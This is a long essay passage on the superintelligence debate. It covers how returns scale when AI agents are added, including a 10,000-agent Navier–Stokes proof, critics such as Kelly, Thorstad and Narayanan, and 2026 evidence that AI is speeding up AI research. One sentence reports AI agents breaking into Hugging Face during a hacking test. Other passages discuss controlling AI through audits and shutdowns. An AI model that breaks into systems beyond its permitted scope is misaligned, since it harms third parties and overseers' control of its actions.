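Even high bandwidth between copies may have a drawback. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they can exchange so little information. Someone who can pass on only a few sentences has to work out what matters, but machines that can send each other everything may never need to. This is a reason to doubt that communication among copies gets better in proportion to its volume, though it isn't decisive, because models trained on human writing do seem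 to pick up many human abstractions.

### Whether the copies add up

A million workers rarely finish a job a million times as fast as one. Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. If a share p of a job can run in parallel on N workers, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

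1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

For example, a project might take one agent 100 days, with 90 days of reading, coding and analysis that many agents can share and 10 days for an experiment that nobody can speed up. The shareable fraction of the work, p, is then 0.9.

| Agents | Days to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.01 | 9.99 |

No number of agents can make this project more than ten times as fast. To speed it up a millionfold, the part that has to happen in sequence would need to take less than nine seconds.

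However, a larger population does not have to work on a single project. A million times as many agents could run a million projects at once, so Amdahl's law limits how soon any one result arrives much more than how many results arrive. Running projects in parallel works well when they are independent, such as fixing bugs in unrelated programs, but poorly when each project needs the result of the one before, as when engineers must build and test one generation of a machine before they can design the next. Running each copy faster speeds up thinking that has to happen in sequence but, like adding more copies, doesn't speed up the experiments.

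Agents also duplicate each other's work, and how much this matters depends on the task. Duplication does the least harm when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, because only one attempt has to succeed. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 1% with 100 agents and 63% with 10,000. A large population can therefore often solve problems that any one member would almost always fail to solve.

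This argument relies heavily on the assumption of independence. If every copy lacks the same necessary idea, 10,000 copies will fail just as one would. Genewein and colleagues discuss a form of this worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Systems that learn mostly from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that large groups might reach ASI even if the barrier keeps every member at human level. That is plausible for work that recombines known ideas, which includes a great deal of useful work. But people eventually got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity by forming new concepts, and if no copy can do that, more copies won't help. The view therefore requires systems that match humans at forming concepts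 as well as at using them.

### What happens when companies add agents

Until recently, researchers had little evidence on any of this. They can now measure what happens when they put more AI agents on a task, although mostly with small teams.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a mid-sized language model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, which share files and a message board. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the full organisation scored 39.0%, against 23.8% for one agent. Across 16 benchmarks the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points, and the organisation did not help with coding. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from more thinking rather than from working with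 other copies. The organisation's main advantage was reaching similar scores about three times as fast.

Coordination took a substantial but manageable share of working time, at 12% with one specialist and 30% with eight. If each of the nine agents had spent 12% of its time on each of the other eight, it would have had only 4% left for anything else. The agents avoided this by reporting mostly through a hierarchy. In Zarov and colleagues' simple model of a hierarchy, the share of time spent on coordination levels off as the organisation grows, whereas it keeps rising if everyone talks to everyone. This is encouraging for the idea that very large groups could work, though nine agents is a small group compared with a company.

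Output grew more slowly than the workforce. Lines of code rose as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so doubling the specialists produced about a third more code. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, where there is less to divide. A millionfold increase in workers would give about 9,000 times as much output at 0.66 and only about 70 times as much at 0.31, but a curve fitted to between one and eight specialists can't be trusted over six orders of magnitude. Some of the shortfall from proportional growth is an artefact, because N leaves out the chief executive. Even if output grew exactly in proportion to the whole team, this method would give an exponent of about 0.73.

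An experiment by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, shows that lines of code are also a doubtful measure of output. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor set swarms of agents to build the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. According to The Decoder, the older swarm ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents made incompatible changes to the same code. In the worst case, 1,173 agents collided 7,771 times over a single file. Cursor's redesigned swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in total. With the same underlying model, it used 9,908 lines of code for the database engine, compared with 64,305 for the older swarm. Better organisation removed most of the waste, so at least some of the poor returns from adding agents come from organisational problems that engineers can fix.

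Other studies also find diminishing returns. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teamwork helps less once a single agent performs well, and that errors spread more easily through a group without a central check on the work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), adding agents at first made each one more efficient, but the work of coordinating them eventually offset the gain. Zarov and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of its Claude Opus 5.5 model in teams of one to a hundred agents, where scores on day-long tasks kept rising as teams grew, but by less and less.

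*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the performance of AI research agents as their number and running time increase. The curve approaches a perfect score as the number of agents grows without limit, because the researchers chose a formula with this property before they fitted it. The close fit is evidence that returns diminish predictably over the range they tested, but it doesn't show whether an unlimited number of agents would solve everything.

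Most of these results probably understate what later systems could do, because many agent teams are general-purpose models with elaborate instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that companies would soon train models for teamwork directly. Zarov and colleagues' results support this. When they put two models without such training into the same organisation, each scored worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks than it had alone.

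### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest test so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of several major mathematical results AI produced that year. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settles the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute posed it for its million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to turn it into a form a computer could check.

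If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or around three per agent each hour. Most agents must have spent most of their time working separately, although one message could reach many readers.

This is the best evidence yet that a very large group of agents can do what a whole research field had not, but it is much weaker evidence that the number of agents was the reason. A hundred mathematicians working on the problem for fifty years would have spent 5,000 working years, more than ten times what the agents needed. The agents were presumably faster or better than an average mathematician at this work, or had a better starting point. OpenAI used a new model much more capable than its public ones, and replaced it with an even better version during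 the run. Zarov and colleagues note that nobody tried the problem with a single agent. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours.

People also did some of the organising. OpenAI staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. After the frictionless problem was solved, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, and gave them the new result. Later, they used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had this help. In a company, senior managers would make these decisions, so the run doesn't show that 10,000 agents can organise themselves.

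The dispute over credit is about where the agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine infinitely many layers of flow to build solutions that blow up. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the missing step was to make that force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had taken that step for the frictionless equations with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. They announced their result hours before OpenAI announced its proof.

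OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of the pair's work. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI or its agents may have benefited from what the pair had typed into its tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, but accepts it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It credits the pair with priority on the frictionless problem with an outside force, and claims Navier–Stokes for itself.

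Whoever is right, the agents could build on a published strategy that two people had developed over several years. The proof is no less an achievement for that, since human mathematicians also build on each other's work, but it's unclear whether 10,000 agents would have found the strategy if nobody had published it. Proofs also suit large groups unusually well, because agents can try many approaches at once without waiting for experiments, a computer can check the result, and only one attempt has to work. Genewein and colleagues think the main question about large groups is how many kinds of problem suit them. One success in mathematics can't answer that question for medicine or engineering.

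The cost of the run may matter as much as its size. OpenAI executives said it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the total was $3 million, each agent cost about $3.40 an hour. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by three quarters every year, the same run would cost about $3 in ten years. Genewein and colleagues imagine a world in which almost anyone could launch one.

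This also gives a reason to doubt that superintelligence would show up first as lost jobs. Nobody had ever employed 10,000 mathematicians on Navier–Stokes, so OpenAI did not replace 10,000 mathematicians. A large AI workforce can grow a long way before it affects employment figures if it works on problems that people were never going to be paid to solve.

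## The view that no such stage is coming, or that it would change little by itself

People who expect a fast feedback loop and people who expect a build-up of copies agree that AI will eventually outperform humanity by a wide margin. Their critics are less united. Some think the idea of such a system is confused, some think nobody has given good reasons to expect one, and some think that what AI can do matters less than what people let it do. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. For example, someone who thinks even very capable AI would change society slowly does not need to argue that AI progress is about to stall.

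### Intelligence is many abilities

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argued that intelligence consists of many abilities, in a mix that differs from one kind of mind to another. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. If intelligence were a single quantity, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it, but they have no scale for doing so. Kelly therefore expected AI to branch into hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things, instead of advancing past humans along a single scale.

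This is another reason to distrust the larger numbers in the debate, but a weaker argument against superintelligence. DeepMind's bar doesn't require a single scale, because a system that does better on every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to sceptics on the forum LessWrong, adds that people can rank minds even if intelligence has many dimensions.

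Kelly argues that no one machine will be better than us at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. But trade-offs limit a machine only at a given level of technology and cost. A modern phone is a compromise between several devices, yet it is a better camera, map and music player than the ones most people owned in 1990. A general-purpose AI can also hand work to specialised programs, as people do.

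Kelly also asked why intelligence should be unlimited when temperature and speed are not, and suggested that people might already be near the maximum. But even if intelligence has a limit, it could be far above the human level. Nothing can travel faster than light, but light is more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. In some fields people were clearly not near the limit. According to *ai is not normal technology*, human efforts to predict protein structures levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold then reached about 90%.

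Kelly was right that AI would be uneven, and no machine yet does everything better than an average person. But he also expected AI to consist of many specialised systems, none of them general-purpose. In 2026, companies use the same kind of language model to draft contracts, fix software and work on open problems in mathematics.

### Whether progress would keep speeding up

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He objects to the next step, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require growth to stay fast while intelligence increases many times over. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models,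 the same gain takes less than eighteen months, and intelligence then grows toward infinity.

Curves like this can fit the past well and still fail to predict the future, as happened with world population. In a famous model from 1960, population became infinite in 2026, and the paper's title gave the date as 13 November, but population growth stopped accelerating long ago.

Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers had to increase their research effort eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep up Moore's law, under which the capacity of chips doubles about every two years. Thorstad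 doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the people working on them.

The chip figures are worse for Thorstad's case than they look. Capacity that doubles every two years for 43 years doubles 21.5 times, a gain of about three millionfold, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity, so r, the returns to research, was about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated if better chips had themselves supplied the extra research effort.

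This would not have gone on forever. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. A high r in the past does not guarantee a high r over the next ten orders of magnitude.

Thorstad also doubts that better hardware brings proportionally more intelligence, and this objection is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had similarly written to Kelly that AI rises one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computation.

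Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Accuracy in protein folding can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. Thorstad invited supporters to name a better measure. In 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, measured software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and found that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. This is the kind of measure he asked for, although a task that takes twice as long does not obviously require twice the intelligence.

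Thorstad is more convincing when he says that supporters carry the burden of proof. Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person produced a large difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

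If Thorstad is right, humans should still control AI development in 2026, and they do. This is weak evidence for him, because most people who expect runaway acceleration think it will start only after AI does nearly all AI research. Rapid progress during 2026 is equally weak evidence against him, since fast growth that later levels off is consistent with his argument.

### Capability is not power

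Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that its effects will still take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean that the effects will be small.

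In their view, a new AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Each step can happen only so fast. Electric generators were in use for nearly forty years before they measurably raised productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but it took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

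An AI that redesigned itself would still face these limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that self-improvement hardly figured in their essay because the obstacles are outside the system, where better technical design can't remove them. Kelly had made a related point about what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. A physicist a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

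Narayanan and Kapoor also want to discuss power instead of intelligence. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another tool, so they compare AI alone with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. People would lose control only if they let capable systems acquire power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this with methods engineers already use, such as audits, restricted access and automatic shutdowns, and that overseeing AI will become a large part of human work.

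*ai is not normal technology* points out that the claim about people who use AI is nearly true by definition, since whatever an AI can do, a person can do by asking it. A more informative question is whether the person adds anything. In chess, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together beat the best computer alone, but according to *ai is not normal technology*, the human stopped contributing around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because it rewards fast calculation. Protein folding and mathematical proof are harder to dismiss this way, since people had years to work on those problems and still fell behind.

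Slow adoption across the economy also wouldn't delay the fast feedback loop, which can run inside the company that makes the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The harm was far from catastrophic, but it arose during development, before any customer had adopted the agents.

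Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts for the economy have done better. They told the team behind AI 2027 that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. In a later note on an Anthropic chart about automation, Narayanan wrote that many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers. These teams release software moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. On the same chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. Narayanan expects that even if AI does every task anyone can specify, people will keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He is interpreting evidence for his own theory, but his interpretation fits the past year better than the prediction that software engineers would become obsolete.

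They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where they think much of the remaining error is chance, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* claims that events are already falsifying both predictions, but the evidence it cites doesn't show this. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and might match them by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute a prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test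 whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests.

Their position on self-improvement has shifted. The 2025 guide said that the thesis would hold even for self-improving AI, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The qualification is sensible, but it exempts the event that the AI Futures Project predicts. The two camps now disagree more about whether anyone will build a closed loop of AI improving AI than about what would follow from one.

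### Nobody knows how to build it

On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees announced online that the kind of AI they were building might kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, it is many technical innovations away. He says making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He thinks the idea that models will work out the rest themselves lets people talk about science-fiction scenarios without discussing technical details. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has similarly argued for years that neural networks need explicit symbolic reasoning as well as scale.

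No one can write down a design for superintelligence, but the same was true of the abilities of today's language models. Engineers choose an architecture, data and a training method, and then find out what the trained model can do. A company could cross an important threshold in the same way, without a theory that predicted where the threshold was. Not knowing what is missing is also a poor basis for Newport's estimate of how far away superintelligence is, because what is missing could be one or two innovations rather than many.

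Newport's argument is also weak against the build-up view, which doesn't require anyone to design a superhuman mind. The argument would work against this view only if AI couldn't reach human level without the missing innovations. That claim can be tested, and general remarks about fairy tales don't settle it.

Newport's view implies that in 2026 language models should remain useful products while the breakthroughs come from elsewhere. He writes that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that play games, study proteins and drive cars, have very little to do with language models. But two days before his post, OpenAI had published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which makes it hard to maintain that these models only produce conveniences.

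No company had built a superintelligence by December 2026. Newport would have predicted this, and so would Kokotajlo and Lifland, because even their fast scenario puts it at the end of 2027.

### Who gains from the talk

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who benefits from the belief that superintelligence will arrive than on whether it will. O'Sullivan argues that this belief helps the companies building AI. A firm that claims to be making humanity's last invention can attract investment without showing a steady profit. By warning of extinction, its leaders present themselves as the only people responsible enough to be in charge. A forecast of human-level AI in five to twenty years is especially convenient because it is close enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone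 to be held to account.

O'Sullivan's best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board's job was to put the organisation's mission ahead of profit. But employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them along with Altman. Within days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with money. The episode shows that a safety mission gave the board little real power, though employees could also have backed Altman because they thought the board had acted badly.

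If O'Sullivan is right, the word "superintelligence" should spread among people who want money or power, whatever happens to the technology, and it has. In May 2026, a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence announced $650 million in funding, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026). In September, President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it, wins. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that such words misdirect public concern and get in the way of good law.

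But investors and presidents would also behave like this if superintelligence really were close, so the spread of the word isn't evidence for or against the forecasts. The motives of those who repeat the forecasts don't settle the question either, because people with something to sell are sometimes right about it. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was no AI industry to promote, and MIRI, which sells no AI, wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. Newport thinks the idea is a fairy tale, but people connected to the companies have convinced him that sincere belief explains much of the companies' reckless behaviour. O'Sullivan's argument is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products, and to look for evidence from people who don't profit from them.

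It is less clear that attention to future AI comes at the expense of people whom AI harms now. O'Sullivan points to warehouse workers whose movements are timed by software, and to content moderators traumatized by the material they must watch. He says governments put their political energy into speculative systems instead. But he acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and also has a section on the risks of very capable models. Lawmakers can evidently address both, although they may still do too little for workers.

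### What the critics would work on instead

Only Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying that superintelligence can't exist. They call it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

| Critic | Whether such a stage is possible | What deserves attention instead |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Highly unlikely, but the chance is above zero | The many kinds of AI that think differently from people |
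| Thorstad | Not ruled out, but the case for it is too weak | Poverty, disease and authoritarianism |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Incoherent or impossible, and AI's effects will be slow | Inequality, concentrated power, and how people use and control AI |
| Newport | Unknown, and many innovations away | Careless experiments and the cyberattacks they could cause |
| O'Sullivan | Left open | Surveillance, working conditions, bias and energy use |

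Thorstad gave his priorities in a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. His list is the furthest from AI, and it follows from his argument. If superintelligence is improbable or distant, money spent on it now could do more good elsewhere, and later generations will know more about the systems they have to make safe.

Several of the other proposals would also appeal to people who fear superintelligence. Kelly supports work on friendly AI, as he supports watching for dangerous asteroids, provided that the small chance of disaster doesn't govern everything else. Newport wants outside intervention in how OpenAI and Anthropic run their research. Narayanan thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses, because such a loop could cost people their say over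 AI. O'Sullivan suggests that developers could be required to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and that treaties could limit the most dangerous research.

The disagreement matters most for policies that would help if one side is right and do harm if the other is. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to powerful models, including ones that anybody can download and modify, because it lets more people build defences and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. They acknowledge that if they are wrong about superintelligence, this could release an AI that nobody can control. Restricting such models to a few closely watched companies would reduce that danger but give those companies the concentrated power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear most.

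## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough

The prediction of a fast feedback loop depends on r, the returns to research, being above 1, so that each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last. Thorstad expects good ideas to become too hard to find for this to happen, while the build-up view can be right whether or not r is above 1. Until recently, both sides argued mostly from the history of other technologies, because AI did too little AI research for anyone to measure its effect. By 2026, AI was doing a great deal of AI research, and companies and outside testers had begun to publish figures.

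Few of these figures measure r directly. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, even if r is well below 1. Suppose that full automation makes research ten times as fast and that r is 0.8. Progress would speed up tenfold, then slow as each doubling took longer than the one before. Someone watching during the speedup could easily mistake the steep acceleration for the start of an explosion.

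### What AI does inside Anthropic

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was four times as much.

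Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people's ability to estimate their own speed presumably hasn't. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

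Another oddity in the code figure came up in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means the mix has changed. Engineers may be using code to replace other work, such as testing ten designs instead of debating them, or they may be writing a lot of code that wasn't worth writing when it took more effort. Both are probably happening, but only the first helps research much.

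Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already removed much of the inefficiency from code that costs millions of dollars to run.

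In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Scores ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as many as the two people spent. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

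### Choosing what to try next

If AI can run any experiment that people describe, progress depends on choosing experiments worth running. Evidence about research taste is therefore more relevant to r than evidence about coding.

Anthropic used records of its researchers' work to test whether Claude could choose the next step in a project better than they did. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what came before, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher goes wrong at one decision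 in five, a model that does better on 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would make the better choice about 29% of the time overall. Such a model would be a useful adviser, but a company that let it make every decision would do worse than one that left them to its researchers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste by results rather than by a judge's opinion. In each of eight open-ended research tasks, a model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, runs the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task set the standard. A model that reaches the same score as that expert with half as much chip time gets a "compute multiplier" of 2, because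 its better taste had the same effect as doubling the compute.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. The faster trend has lasted less than a year, or about three doublings, but it is the strongest published evidence that AI research taste is improving quickly.

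However, the quality of the final results improved at a constant rate. The margin by which a run's final score beat that of a deliberately weak solution doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right, because the experts' scores rise slowly near the end of a run. If an expert gains almost nothing in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month figure is the better guide if AI progress consists of reaching foreseeable results sooner, and the 14.6-month figure is better if progress depends on results that the best people would not reach at all.

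TasteVal also makes the models look better than they are by giving them a quick, reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts did not have to do the harder version. But this version is closer to the work of researchers at the frontier, who often have to invent their own measure of progress. The benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the ability to find one, which is part of taste.

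AI has done worse in tests of choosing what to research. Political scientists Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading scholar but mostly failed to pick better questions. On TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

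*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially and that the original chart showed the length of tasks doubling every four months. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

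The exact task lengths have become unreliable, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The exponential trend is well established, but estimates this imprecise can't show whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

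Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would a person's. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Epoch is a small research group, not an AI company, but AI research also involves planning studies and identifying their main findings.

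### Progress at about twice the old pace

AI's help with research should make AI itself improve faster, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic checking whether it does. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on interviews with about fifteen employees and on internal data about unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

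The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was only 1.4, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

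METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace of progress by roughly 70%. The amount of code rose eightfold, output rose about fourfold by the staff's own estimate, and the pace of progress less than doubled. These figures come from different months, but they are consistent with other parts of research limiting the gain from faster coding.

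Outsiders can't check the most important part of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep rivals from using the information. Its public statements had slightly understated its data. In August it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The redactions make the estimate harder to trust in detail, though METR's staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate and had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

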